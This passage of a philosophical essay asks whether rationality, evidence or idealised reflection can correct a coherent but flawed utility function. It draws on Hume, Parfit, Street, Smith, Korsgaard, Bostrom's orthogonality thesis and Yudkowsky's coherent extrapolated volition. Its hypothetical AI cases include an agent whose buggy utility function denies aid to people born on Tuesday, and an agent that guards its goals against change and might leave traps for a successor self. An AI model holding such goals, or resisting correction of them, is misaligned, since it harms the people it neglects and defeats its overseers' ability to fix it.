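Suppose the coin has heads on both sides, and Clara and Dan each bet a dollar on every flip. Dan will lose nearly every time, and this is a loss by his own utility function because he wanted the money. AIXI with a dogmatic prior likewise collected less reward than random guessing would have. The Tuesday agent loses nothing, because ten units of aid to other people is a perfect result under its utility function, and it achieves that result. An agent with a bad prior therefore tends to lose things it cares about, whereas the harm from a bad utility function tends to fall on everyone else.

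Evidence can also correct a bad prior if the agent has a little doubt about it. Suppose Dan gives a probability of 0.1 per cent to the hypothesis that the coin behaves like Clara's urn. The probability of nine heads in a row is 1/10 on Clara's hypothesis and 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/10, or about one in 3.6 million, on Dan's. After nine heads, Bayesian updating raises his credence in Clara's hypothesis to 99.7 per cent.

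David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in 1962. Take two Bayesian agents with priors P and Q who see the same sequence of observations. Suppose that P gives probability zero only to events to which Q also gives probability zero. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the largest difference between their predictions shrinks to nothing:

max over E of |P(E given the first n observations) − Q(E given the first n observations)| → 0.

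(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, and E ranges over events that may involve the entire infinite future.) Even if the agents start with very different opinions, they will end up expecting the same things.

Dan's original prior and Clara's both give every finite run of heads and tails some probability, but that isn't enough to meet the condition. Dan is certain that half the flips will be heads in the long run, because his urn corrects any imbalance. Clara thinks the long-run share could equally well be any number from 0 to 1, so she gives exactly one half a probability of zero. So the theorem doesn't apply to them, and if the coin always lands heads, their predictions move further apart. After 98 heads, she expects another with probability 99/100 and he expects it with probability 1/100. If he instead gives Clara's hypothesis a prior probability of 1/1000, he gives every event at least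 a thousandth of the probability she does. The condition then holds, and she can be certain that his predictions will approach hers.

The theorem sets no limit on how long this will take. It also requires both agents to see the same observations. An agent that chooses its own actions may avoid the observations it would learn from, as AIXI does when its prior implies that trying anything new leads to hell.

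### Whether anything plays the part of observation for utilities

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies only to probabilities. If the Tuesday agent and an agent with the intended function start with the same prior and watch the world forever, they will agree about every prediction, including how much each person would benefit from aid, but they will never agree about who should get it.

When experience seems to test a person's values, it may only be correcting her beliefs about how to achieve them. Suppose someone who has always wanted to be a lawyer spends a year in a law firm and hates it. If what she valued was a satisfying life, the year corrected her belief that being a lawyer would give her one, and her final value is unchanged. If she valued being a lawyer for its own sake, satisfying or not, her misery does not show that her utility function was wrong, because a utility function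 does not predict how she will feel. The misery may still cause her to change what she values, but decision theory has no rule for whether it should.

An agent that divides its credence between two utility functions is better placed, since observations could in principle favour one over the other. But an observation can do this only if it is more likely when one function is correct than when the other is. Clara's and Dan's hypotheses about the coin each give a definite probability to nine heads, but the claim that everyone's welfare matters equally doesn't by itself give a probability to any observation, so Bayesian updating has no likelihoods to use.

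So the agent needs a further assumption that links moral truth to something observable, for instance that people tend to find true moral claims plausible. If that assumption is true, moral intuitions can serve as the missing observations. Cuneo would say that scientists also rely on assumptions about evidence that no observation can establish. He is right, but scientists agree on many of theirs, and when an assumption is badly wrong they can observe the resulting failures, such as a bridge collapsing.

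### What the tests presuppose

A defender of parity can reply that these tests help only people who already accept the standards behind them. Dan agrees that he has lost every bet, but he takes this as a sign that his luck is about to change. A good record is a reason to use a method only if past success is a guide to future success, which Dan disputes. Choosing a way to measure accuracy also takes judgement, as Lewis found when his measure favoured λ = 0. The convergence theorem assumes that both agents update as Bayesians, and its guarantee holds only with probability 1 according to one of the priors whose reliability is in question.

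In addition, facts about which methods predict well matter only to those who care about being right. Lenman imagines a similar case, in which an accurate handbook on catching fish falls into the hands of two highly intelligent species, cows and seals. Both admire the research, but it gives only the seals a reason to act.

This reply shows that beliefs have no more of a neutral foundation than values do, but an important difference remains. Dan and Clara agree that the coin landed heads and that Dan had given this a probability of 1/11. Dan also wanted to predict correctly, if only to win his bets, so he has failed by his own standard, even though he draws a strange conclusion about the next flip. The Tuesday agent's choices fail only when scored by the intended function, which the agent doesn't care about.

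This difference would disappear if agents had no more reason to want accurate beliefs than to want correct values. In their review of Cowie's *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, Cuneo and Case describe people like the passengers in the film *Wall-E*, whom machines look after so well that they can satisfy all their desires without thinking rationally. Cuneo and Case believe that even these people would have reason to avoid ignorance and superstition. That may be true, but such people are unusual. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with true beliefs about how to achieve it. The Tuesday agent needs to know where the aid is and when people were born, but adopting the correct utility function would lower its score.

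A definition of ideal rationality can make some use of this. It can require a prior that gives at least a little credence to a very wide range of hypotheses, because an agent with such a prior can often recover from its mistakes. This would rule out Dan, but not the version of him who reserved one part in a thousand for Clara's hypothesis. A definition of an ideally moral agent could likewise require some credence in a wide range of moral theories, but that wouldn't correct the agent's mistakes until it had some evidence that favoured one theory over another.

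## Whether reason can fault a coherent utility function

The objection from a buggy utility function assumes that rationality governs beliefs and choices but not final values. If some coherent utility functions are irrational in themselves, a perfectly rational agent couldn't have them. Such an agent would already be partly moral, or wholly moral if rationality ruled out every function except the right one.

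### Hume and the scratched finger

David Hume denied that reason could fault a coherent set of preferences. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort. The second example shows that he wasn't defending selfishness.

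Hume argued that reason deals with truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way. A passion, his word for desires as well as emotions, doesn't represent anything, just as thirst doesn't, so it can't be false. He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it depends on something that doesn't exist, or when they choose means that won't work. But he thought the mistake in both cases was in a belief. If someone is desperate to escape a ghost, for example, their mistake is believing that the ghost exists.

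Philosophers who follow Hume usually restrict his claim to intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Michael Smith (2025) describes how hard the claim became to accept after the Second World War. The emotivists of the 1930s held that basic moral judgements express desires, not beliefs, so argument could resolve a moral dispute only if one side was wrong about the facts. Many philosophers found it incredible that the Allies and the Nazis might ultimately differ only in what they wanted. Their discomfort doesn't refute Hume, which would require describing a coherent final value and explaining what is irrational about it.

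### Parfit's hedonist

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much and that he will be the one who feels it. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone does. He resembles the agent with the Tuesday bug, which ignored other people because of the day they were born, except that he ignores his own future suffering.

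Parfit thought the preference was irrational because it draws an arbitrary line. More broadly, he was arguing against the view that all reasons for action come from what people want. On that view, the man may have no reason today to avoid agony next Tuesday, but Parfit thought he plainly has one.

Decision theory gives Parfit less support than one might expect. Suppose the man is due to have a minor procedure on Wednesday that will cause 1 unit of pain. On Monday a surgeon offers to replace it with an agonising operation on Tuesday that will cause 100 units, for a fee he minds as much as 0.1 units of pain. He scores the operation plus the fee at −0.1 and the procedure at −1, so he pays. On Tuesday he cares about the pain he is about to feel, so he pays again to switch back, and has now paid two fees for the procedure he was already due to have.

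This looks like the dean's series of swaps, but the man can avoid it by thinking ahead. If he knows on Monday that he will cancel on Tuesday, he has no reason to pay the first fee. If the surgeon lets him sign away his right to cancel, he will sign. The only trouble is that his preferences, though coherent at any one time, change at midnight.

That trouble disappears if he is indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times, even while he is feeling it. His utility function is then minus the total pain he feels on the other six days. If he ranks gambles by the expected value of this function, his preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and nobody can exploit him through a series of swaps.

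Perhaps rationality requires values to be simple as well as coherent, just as scientists prefer simple theories to theories with ad hoc exceptions. This requirement would count against both Parfit's hedonist and the Tuesday bug. But simplicity seems to be different from morality. The requirement would also count against a mother's special concern for her own children, which is an exception to equal concern for everyone, and it would not count against a machine that values only paperclips.

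### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street defended agents like Parfit's hedonist in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post in reply, describes her two interpretations of the case. In the first, the man's preferences change every Tuesday, almost as if a new agent took over his body for the day. His earlier self plans to put the agony on Tuesday, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plan.

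In the second, he is indifferent at all times. Street calls him Indy and argues that he seems much less irrational once we imagine him in detail. Through some quirk of evolution, he becomes detached from pain for a regular period that happens to coincide with Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk walking calmly over hot coals. He feels pain on those days but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way.

The blog post objects that Indy doesn't really care about Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He is responding to a difference in the experience, and it is ordinary to prefer having pain when it won't cause suffering. The post therefore proposes a test in which Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, which a machine ensures feels exactly as bad as on any other day, and moderate suffering on Wednesday.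 If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original hedonist.

The test isolates the preference Parfit had in mind, but it doesn't prove that the preference is irrational, because the post appeals to intuition at that point. Street could accept that Indy chooses Tuesday and still deny that the choice is a mistake.

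She denies it because of her general theory, a form of constructivism. On this theory, what an agent has reason to do follows from what the agent already values, together with the non-normative facts. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives the example of a traveller who judges that she must get to Rome immediately but doesn't realise that she can only do so by plane. She has a reason to take the plane, because her own judgement commits her to taking the necessary means. When an agent's judgements conflict, the more deeply held one takes precedence. Someone who wants a bowl of chilli, but more deeply wants a long life, has most reason to refuse the chilli if it contains nuts and she is allergic to them.

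A coherent agent with terrible values is a harder case for this theory. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, whose values don't conflict and whose overriding aim is to make other people suffer. Street's theory implies that he has reason to torture people and would find no reason to stop, however much he reflected. It can also imply that someone has no reason to save a drowning child, even if doing so would require no sacrifice, when nothing in her values supports it.

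Street accepts the result about Caligula and defends it partly by arguing that such a being would be much stranger than the name suggests. The historical Caligula presumably wanted affection and admiration as well as victims, so a critic might have found some conflict in his values, but the ideally coherent version has none. Other people's own values still give them reasons to stop him, and they can call him cruel, but they can't claim that he has overlooked anything.

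Parfit's side avoids this conclusion, but it has to accept that some facts about reasons don't depend on anyone's attitudes. It must also explain how people could know these facts, which Street's separate argument from evolution is meant to make difficult. Objecting to arbitrary distinctions isn't enough to fault Caligula, because he may treat all his victims alike, whatever day it is. Parfit must say that suffering itself gives everyone a reason to prevent it. Anyone who has been in agony will find this plausible, but it is a substantive claim about what matters, and Hume thought reason couldn't supply such claims.

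*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises a different difficulty for Street. Suppose someone judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. On Street's theory, judgements that conflict this directly aren't genuine judgements, so neither produces a reason. She then seems to have no reason to choose either dish, though both are cheap and nourishing. This may be a serious problem for a theory about ordinary people, but neither an ideally rational agent nor Caligula would make such conflicting judgements.

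### Smith's convergence argument

Several philosophers have tried to show that Caligula is irrational without first assuming any moral facts. Michael Smith made one of the best-known attempts in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that something is desirable for its own sake if everyone would desire it for its own sake once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. People meet that standard only if they have no false beliefs about how to achieve what they want and they desire what would attract them if they imagined it vividly. Their desires must also be general, unified and coherent.

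Smith saw that people could meet all these requirements and still want very different things. He therefore added that the desires had to be ones that every possible such reasoner would share. If everybody alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and people who wanted something else would be subject to a different morality.

Smith expected this agreement to come from moral argument. In the method called reflective equilibrium, people compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever they are less sure of until the two fit. Smith thought that a rational person who judges something desirable comes to desire it, so if reasoners came to agree about what is desirable, their desires would follow, and Caligula's would have to change.

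Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith called this attempt a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. Both bring their beliefs and desires into equilibrium, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could justify to one another.

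If two coherent reasoners disagree and only one of them is ideal, the other must have started from bad premises. But to know which premises are bad, we would need to know what is really desirable, and the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that. In 1994, Smith blamed lasting disagreement on groupthink and intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't define either without assuming which moral views ideal reasoners would reach.

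The failure matters beyond Smith's theory. Making beliefs coherent preserves the faults of the beliefs one starts from, so a careful reasoner with atrocious starting points may end up with an atrocious equilibrium. Smith thinks the result could even support the view that there are no moral facts, if morality requires all ideal reasoners to agree and nothing guarantees that they will.

### Smith's argument from robust agency

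Smith's replacement begins with the concept of an agent. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, gets its nourishment efficiently from its host, and we can say this without approving of parasites. Agents, in Smith's view, are things that learn about the world and use what they learn to satisfy their desires. An ideal agent does both as well as possible, and robustly, meaning that its success doesn't depend on luck.

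Suppose Nora is sixty and wants a quiet retirement. She can have it only if she didn't ruin her health or spend all her money at thirty, and only if nobody has robbed or deceived her since. If her younger self and her neighbours refrained only because they happened not to want to do those things, her success is fragile, since she would have failed if their desires had been slightly different.

Smith's remedy is to make two intrinsic desires part of being an ideal agent. One is that everyone have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy desires. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, unless that use is itself an interference. He calls these helping and not interfering. An ideal agent also needs enough self-control to act well when one of these desires temporarily fails, and it must live among other ideal agents.

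On Smith's account, what anyone has reason to do depends on what their ideal counterpart would want them to do. Every agent that can understand the options therefore has reasons to help and not interfere, whatever it wants. Beyond that, people have reason to do whatever they like. In the 2025 version of the argument, Smith says Hume's position is contradictory because ideal agents would be free to have any intrinsic desires and yet would need particular ones. Smith's claim in the 2024 version is more modest. There, Smith compares two accounts of an ideal agent that are equally compatible with science and prefers the one on which ideal agents succeed more robustly, but leaves open whether a third might be better.

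If the argument works, even Caligula has reason to leave people alone. These reasons protect every agent, including infants and sharks, and perhaps some insects. They also count against the Tuesday bug if people need the aid to go on acting at all. Smith concedes that the argument leaves the weights of the reasons vague, and he suggests that further moral reasoning or agreed social rules could make them more precise. The argument is also vague about what counts as interference. Extreme agony interferes with someone's ability to act and a faint twinge doesn't, but there is no exact point between them where interference begins.

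The argument is weaker where it moves from the agent's own success to the success of others. Nora is safer from burglars if her neighbours want to help her. Her own desire to help them may earn her some goodwill, but it doesn't directly protect her. Smith therefore requires the ideal agent's companions to be ideal too. That seems to make having good companions part of being a good agent, although chess players don't become better because their opponents are generous. A follower of Hume could say instead that an ideal agent is one powerful enough to protect itself. Smith answers that power might fail in slightly different circumstances, but goodwill might fail too, which is why he needs self-control as a backup.

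The argument about earlier and later selves has a similar gap. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects its utility function from change, so its later self will normally want what its earlier self wanted. The earlier self doesn't need a separate desire to respect whatever it might want later. If a cosmic ray changed the agent's goals anyway, the earlier self might well have left traps to stop the later self from achieving the new ones. Smith would count this as a failure of agency because the later self can't get what it wants, but it is a success by the agent's original utility function. Decision theory doesn't require an agent to care about satisfying desires it might acquire, so the argument relies on a standard of success that a coherent agent may reject.

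### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Christine Korsgaard also tries to derive morality from agency, but she starts from reflection. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she observes that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need some conception of themselves, such as being a teacher or a mother, that makes certain things worth doing. They can give up any particular identity, but they will always need one because they are reflective creatures. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity. She then argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so nobody can consistently value their own humanity without valuing everyone else's.

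Her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) explains why an agent can't ignore this. An action has to come from the person as a whole, and someone who followed each impulse as it arose would be a collection of impulses, not a person. To be an agent, one must unify oneself under principles that hold generally, and Korsgaard thinks only the moral law can do this properly. A wicked action is therefore defective as an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is defective as a house.

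Gibbard introduced his coherent Caligula in a discussion of the earlier book. Caligula can value his own power of choice as the source of everything worthwhile in his life and place no value on anyone else's. He can agree that his victims have reasons to resist him and take this into account when he hires guards. To rule him out, Korsgaard needs the premise that reasons are public in a sense that binds him as well as his victims, which is very close to the conclusion she is trying to reach. Caligula also seems fairly unified, since everything he does serves a single aim.

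David Enoch made a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard is right that every agent, by being an agent, aims to constitute itself under the moral law. A sceptic can answer that he is content to be a shmagent, something that does almost everything agents do but lacks that aim. Enoch compares this to chess. Trying to checkmate the opponent may be part of what it is to play chess, but that gives someone a reason to try only if they have a reason to play.

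Luca Ferrero and others reply that a chess player can leave the board and decide by other standards whether to go back, but deciding whether to be an agent is already an exercise of agency. The shmagent can't ask his question from outside agency, because asking questions and weighing the answers are things agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to stop playing a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day might not care whether he wins.

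Ferrero's reply works for a thin notion of agency, like the one in decision theory, because anyone who deliberates about whether to weigh options is already weighing them. But Caligula is an agent in this sense, and so is a machine that wants only paperclips. Korsgaard needs a thicker notion to exclude them, but a being could fall outside that notion and still make plans, so a machine that was only a shmagent could still turn all the steel in the world into paperclips.

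### Whether full understanding makes an agent impartial

Smith and Korsgaard look for morality in what an agent must be like, whereas the British philosopher David Pearce looks for it in what a perfectly rational agent would know. In an online discussion of decision theory, he described a woman called Jane who gives great weight to what she will want tomorrow, less to what she will want in thirty years, and almost none to what a cow wants. Pearce thinks evolution gave her this bias by making her identify strongly with some points of view and hardly at all with others, and that she would be much less prone to it if she were ideally rational.

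One can reconstruct the argument in four steps:

1. An ideally rational agent fully understands what every experience is like.
2. To understand agony fully is to want it to stop.
3. Agony is no less bad for belonging to someone else.
4. So an ideally rational agent wants everyone's agony to stop, and gives its own no special weight.

The English philosopher R. M. Hare had earlier proposed a principle that would support the second step. As Smith reports it, anyone who knows that he would have a preference of a certain strength in some situation already has an equally strong preference about what happens in that situation. Suppose Jane knows that in the cow's place she would want, with strength 8, to live. By Hare's principle, she now wants, with strength 8, to live if she is ever in the cow's place. If she must also treat cases alike regardless of who is in which place, she has to weigh this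 preference against her wish for a hamburger, which has a strength of, say, 2. Hare thought that anyone who did this consistently would become a utilitarian.

Hare called his principle a conceptual truth, but Smith thinks it plainly isn't. People often know they would want something in other circumstances without now wanting to get it in those circumstances. A recovering alcoholic may know that after one drink he would badly want another, and hope that nobody would give it to him. One could treat Hare's principle as a requirement of rationality, but then it assumes that Hume was wrong, so it can't help prove that he was.

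Pearce could insist that Jane understands the cow's agony only if she feels it herself, including the urge to make it stop. But decision theory doesn't require that kind of understanding. A paperclip maximiser could predict exactly what a cow will do and what would relieve its agony, which may be all that the maximiser's plans require. If it had to simulate the cow's experience to do this, the simulated cow would want the pain to stop, but the maximiser could use the result without sharing that wish. Caligula might want to understand agony as fully as possible so that he can cause more of it.

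Sharing someone's pain doesn't guarantee a wish to help them either. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. This might well stop someone with the condition from kicking a dog, but it would also give her a reason to look away when somebody else kicked one.

Pearce thinks that Jane would be less biased if she accepted Parfit's view that there is no deep fact about whether she will be the same person in thirty years. Accepting it might lead her to care more about the cow, but it might instead lead her to care less about herself in thirty years. The view makes a sharp difference between the two concerns harder to defend, but it doesn't determine which one she should adjust.

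### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Hume's idea a new form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Intelligence and goals are "orthogonal" in the sense that they can vary independently, like positions along two axes at right angles on a graph. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

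The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system can't have a goal too complicated for its memory to hold. A highly intelligent system whose goal is to be stupid won't stay highly intelligent for long. Bostrom also claims only that the other combinations are possible, not that they are equally likely or equally easy to build.

AIXI gives the thesis some support, since reversing its rewards leaves it just as well defined. (This shows that great intelligence and a terrible goal are compatible in principle, not that anyone could build an agent with both.)

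The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Bostrom allows that there might be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. An agent could still be superb at prediction and planning while lacking whatever faculty it needs to understand those facts. It would then be very intelligent but not fully rational. So Parfit and Bostrom could both be right, because Parfit is talking about rationality in a rich sense and Bostrom about intelligence in a narrow sense.

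*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Parfit's hedonist to argue against Bostrom. It claims that if the hedonist were fully rational, he would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad his pain is, and would start to care about all days equally. It then extends the point to a mind ten million times smarter than von Neumann. Such a mind would notice that Tuesday pain feels like any other pain. But the hedonist already knows that, so his preference isn't the result of missing information or poor reasoning in Bostrom's sense. Greater intelligence would change his preference only if it brought with it the ability to recognise what matters, and defenders of the thesis deny that it does.

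### Whether knowledge is enough

Michele Campolo, who writes about AI alignment, defends a claim that conflicts more directly with Bostrom's. He argues that any conscious agent with enough knowledge acts morally, whatever goals it began with. The claim doesn't cover unconscious machines, so one could have any amount of knowledge and any goal without being a counterexample.

Consciousness makes the claim more plausible because it gives an agent a way to learn about value. Anyone who has burned a hand knows something about pain that they couldn't have learned from a diagram of nerves. An agent with this knowledge could then learn that other beings feel pain much like its own. This knowledge leads to moral action only if it changes what the agent does.

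This last step is the weakest. When an agent learns from its own case that pain is bad, it may learn only that it wants its own pain to stop. Caligula knows that he wants his own pain to stop and that his victims want theirs to stop, which is why he chose torture. If "bad" means that everyone has a reason to prevent pain, it isn't clear that being burned taught Caligula this, and someone would have to explain how it could.

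Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, gives a reason to doubt that even complete moral knowledge would be enough to make an agent act morally. He imagines two communities that use different normative concepts. The first community's concept favours killing one person to save five, while the second's favours letting the five die. Both communities may know every fact about both concepts and still disagree in action, because the first kills the one person and the second doesn't. If this is possible, a conscious agent could know exactly what morality requires and guide its actions by something else.

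Campolo's defenders might point out that people often change when they learn more. Someone who visits a slaughterhouse may give up meat the same day. But most visitors already dislike causing pain, so the visit, like the would-be lawyer's year in a law firm, may have changed only their beliefs about means. A real test would require someone who had no such concern beforehand and acquired it from knowledge alone.

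Even a failed test might not settle the matter, since a defender could always reply that the unmoved person didn't yet know enough. If "enough" means whatever amount of knowledge would produce moral action, the claim is true of any agent that knowledge could move, but it leaves open whether knowledge could move Caligula. A more modest version is probably true of many people who already care a little about others, namely that they tend to act better as they learn more. But it relies on that existing concern, and the Tuesday agent has none for anyone born on a Tuesday.

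## Whether idealised reflection can correct a flawed utility function

Most people are less settled in their values than Caligula. They regret things they once wanted, and suspect they would have wanted something else if they had known more or thought more clearly. Some philosophers build a theory of value on this experience. They hold that a person's true values are the ones they would have after learning more and reflecting better, a process called idealisation. A bug in someone's present values is then anything idealisation would remove. If this is right, people can be mistaken about what to value even if moral realism is false.

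### A formula for true values

Let I be a procedure that turns an agent A into an improved agent, I(A). The general formula is:

X is valuable for A if and only if, and because, I(A) would value X.

The word "because" distinguishes this view from moral realism. On the idealising view, the attitudes of I(A) make X valuable for A. A realist could agree that fully informed people would notice that suffering is bad, but would hold that it is bad whatever anyone thinks. Their attitudes would only indicate its badness, as a thermometer indicates the temperature. The formula also gives each agent a separate standard, whereas Firth's impartial observer provides one for everybody.

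Philosophers disagree about what idealised reflection should include. According to Loeb (1995), Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive the greatest possible criticism by facts and logic. Others add vivid imagination, a calm mood or empathy.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that idealisation is of little use for some agents. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might store its utility function in one part of its program. Engineers could make it more knowledgeable and intelligent without changing that function, and it would still want paperclips. They could learn what it values by reading the program, without idealising it. Carlsmith assumes that people don't store their values in one place. They have a tangle of desires, principles and habits, which idealisation has to turn into something like a utility function.

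Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, suggest that people may have a hidden utility function. The brain seems to contain several systems for valuing options, including one that plans ahead and one that repeats whatever worked before. People's choices may be inconsistent because these systems compete, even if the planning system is fairly consistent. But Muehlhauser and Helm favour the planning system because people would endorse it on reflection, so their suggestion still depends on idealisation.

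### Railton's better-informed adviser

On the simplest version of the formula, what is good for someone is whatever they would want for themselves if they knew everything. A person who knew everything wouldn't want to learn anything more, but it doesn't follow that learning isn't good for the rest of us.

The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by making the idealised self an adviser. Suppose a person, A, gains complete and vivid knowledge of their own nature, history and circumstances, and stops making mistakes about how to achieve their ends. Railton calls the improved person A+. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to seek it, supposing that A+ were about to take A's place. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

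Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this, and knows that milk would worsen his condition while clear fluids would soon make him feel better. So Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. Lonnie has good reason to take this advice, because it serves his existing desire to feel better.

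Railton departs from the general formula in holding that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. He compares Lonnie-Plus to an ideally informed person who assigns a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a uranium sample. The person's judgement is an excellent guide to the chance, but the laws of physics determine what the chance is. Railton also warns that perfect knowledge might change the interests it was meant to reveal, just as asking people about their preferences can change what they prefer.

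So far, this is an account of what is good for a person, which may differ from what is right. Railton borrows Hume's example of a knave who understands what justice is, admits that he is unjust, and doesn't care. More information might only make him better at stealing. Railton bases moral rightness on the interests of everyone affected, so the knave can act wrongly while doing what is best for himself.

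### Lewis on what we would value

David Lewis's version of the formula refers to "us" instead of a single person. His 1989 symposium paper, *Dispositional Theories of Value*, defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't doesn't value smoking, at least at that moment. The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. For example, a couple deciding whether to have children would need to imagine in detail what each life would be like.

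Lewis also asks who "we" are. The answer makes no practical difference if everyone would value the same things under ideal conditions, which Smith's convergence claim required of all possible reasoners. Otherwise, something can be a value for one group but not for another.

One could guarantee agreement by defining rationality to include valuing the right things. Smith, in his contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value*, quotes Lewis's complaint that this only juggles terms. Smith disagrees because he thinks that moral requirements are requirements of reason and that a malicious person is insensitive to good reasons. But Lewis's complaint is hard to answer if idealisation is supposed to define true values, because we would have to know what the right things to value are before we could say which conditions are ideal.

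### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

Lewis's definition seems to make values depend on what people are like. If a drug in the water supply gave everyone a lasting taste for cruelty, cruelty might seem to become valuable. Yudkowsky denies this in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He imagines being slipped a pill that makes him want to kill people. He might then kill, but killing still wouldn't be right, because "right" refers to a particular, very long list of questions, such as whether anyone died, and whether people are happy and in control of their own lives. It doesn't mean "whatever I want at the time". The answers to these questions would stay the same even though the pill would stop him from caring about them.

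In programming terms, Yudkowsky's "right" is a function that takes one input, an act, and evaluates it by a fixed standard. A function with two inputs would also take a person, and would evaluate the act by what that person wants.

Units of length can work in a similar way. Suppose a kingdom defines the foot as the length of the king's foot on a certain day. If his feet swell a year later, his doors are still the same number of feet tall, because "foot" still refers to the length his foot had on that day.

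The standard also covers arguments that would persuade Yudkowsky if he heard them. His present opinions only approximate it, so they can be wrong. Nobody can write the standard out in full, because it is too large and people don't know exactly how they make moral judgements. But Yudkowsky thinks there can still be a fact about what it implies. His analogy is a person who can see at a glance what remainder a group of objects leaves when divided by five. Seventeen objects leave a remainder of two, whether or not this person knows any arithmetic.

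On this view, people can truthfully say that the Tuesday agent acts wrongly. But if the agent had its own word for whatever its utility function ranks highly, it could just as truthfully say that equal treatment doesn't meet that standard. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of result, since he doesn't think any moral argument would move a paperclip maximiser.

### Whether an agent can know that its values are right

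Yudkowsky holds that an agent's fundamental values determine what its word "right" refers to. The philosopher Richard Chappell objects that, if so, the agent could know that its fundamental values are right before any moral inquiry. It wouldn't need to know what those values are. Similarly, if a kingdom defined one foot as the length of the king's foot on a certain day, anyone who knew the definition could know that the king's foot was one foot long that day without knowing how long that was.

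Chappell finds this sort of infallibility implausible. People can wonder, apparently without confusion, whether the values they would hold after perfect reflection would be correct. He also imagines two people who disagree about abortion and would never change their minds, whatever they learned. On Yudkowsky's view, they seem to be using "right" for two different standards, in which case they don't really disagree.

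Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that what the agent knows in advance has almost no content. We know that the total of a restaurant bill is whatever correct addition would give, but we still have to add it up. A slaveholder could know that his fundamental values are right and still be wrong to think they permit slavery, because he has never worked out what they imply. People also often deceive themselves about what they value, so any of their moral convictions could turn out to be false.

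This is a good reply for human beings, but it relies on their ignorance of their own values. The Tuesday agent may know exactly what its fundamental values are, because its function is short and it can read its own code. It would then also know that those values meet the standard they define. Yudkowsky can answer that this standard isn't what people mean by "right". But then a person who understood human values just as completely would be infallible about what people do mean by "right", and Chappell's doubt about whether those values are correct would make no sense.

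Wei Dai, who took part in the same discussion, more cautiously suggested that working out what people would want on reflection may be a good way to learn about morality, but not what morality consists in. This is compatible with Chappell's doubt, but it raises the question of why reflection should be a reliable guide.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed a practical use for idealisation. The designers of a powerful AI system would have it work out and follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, instead of giving it a fixed list of values. This volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The system would act on these wishes where they agree. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that this allows for moral progress, whereas a fixed list would preserve the opinions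 of whoever wrote it. This approach might also have saved the Tuesday agent's designers from their mistake, although a mistake in describing the extrapolation could be just as harmful. Muehlhauser and Helm leave open whose values to extrapolate, by what method, and how far the results would agree.

### Choosing how to idealise

Brainwashing and blows to the head can also change people's values, so the theory needs a criterion for which changes are improvements. The criterion can't be that a change leads to true values, because on this theory values are true only if the right procedure leads to them. Idealisation had been Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of value, but he found problems with every way of choosing the procedure.

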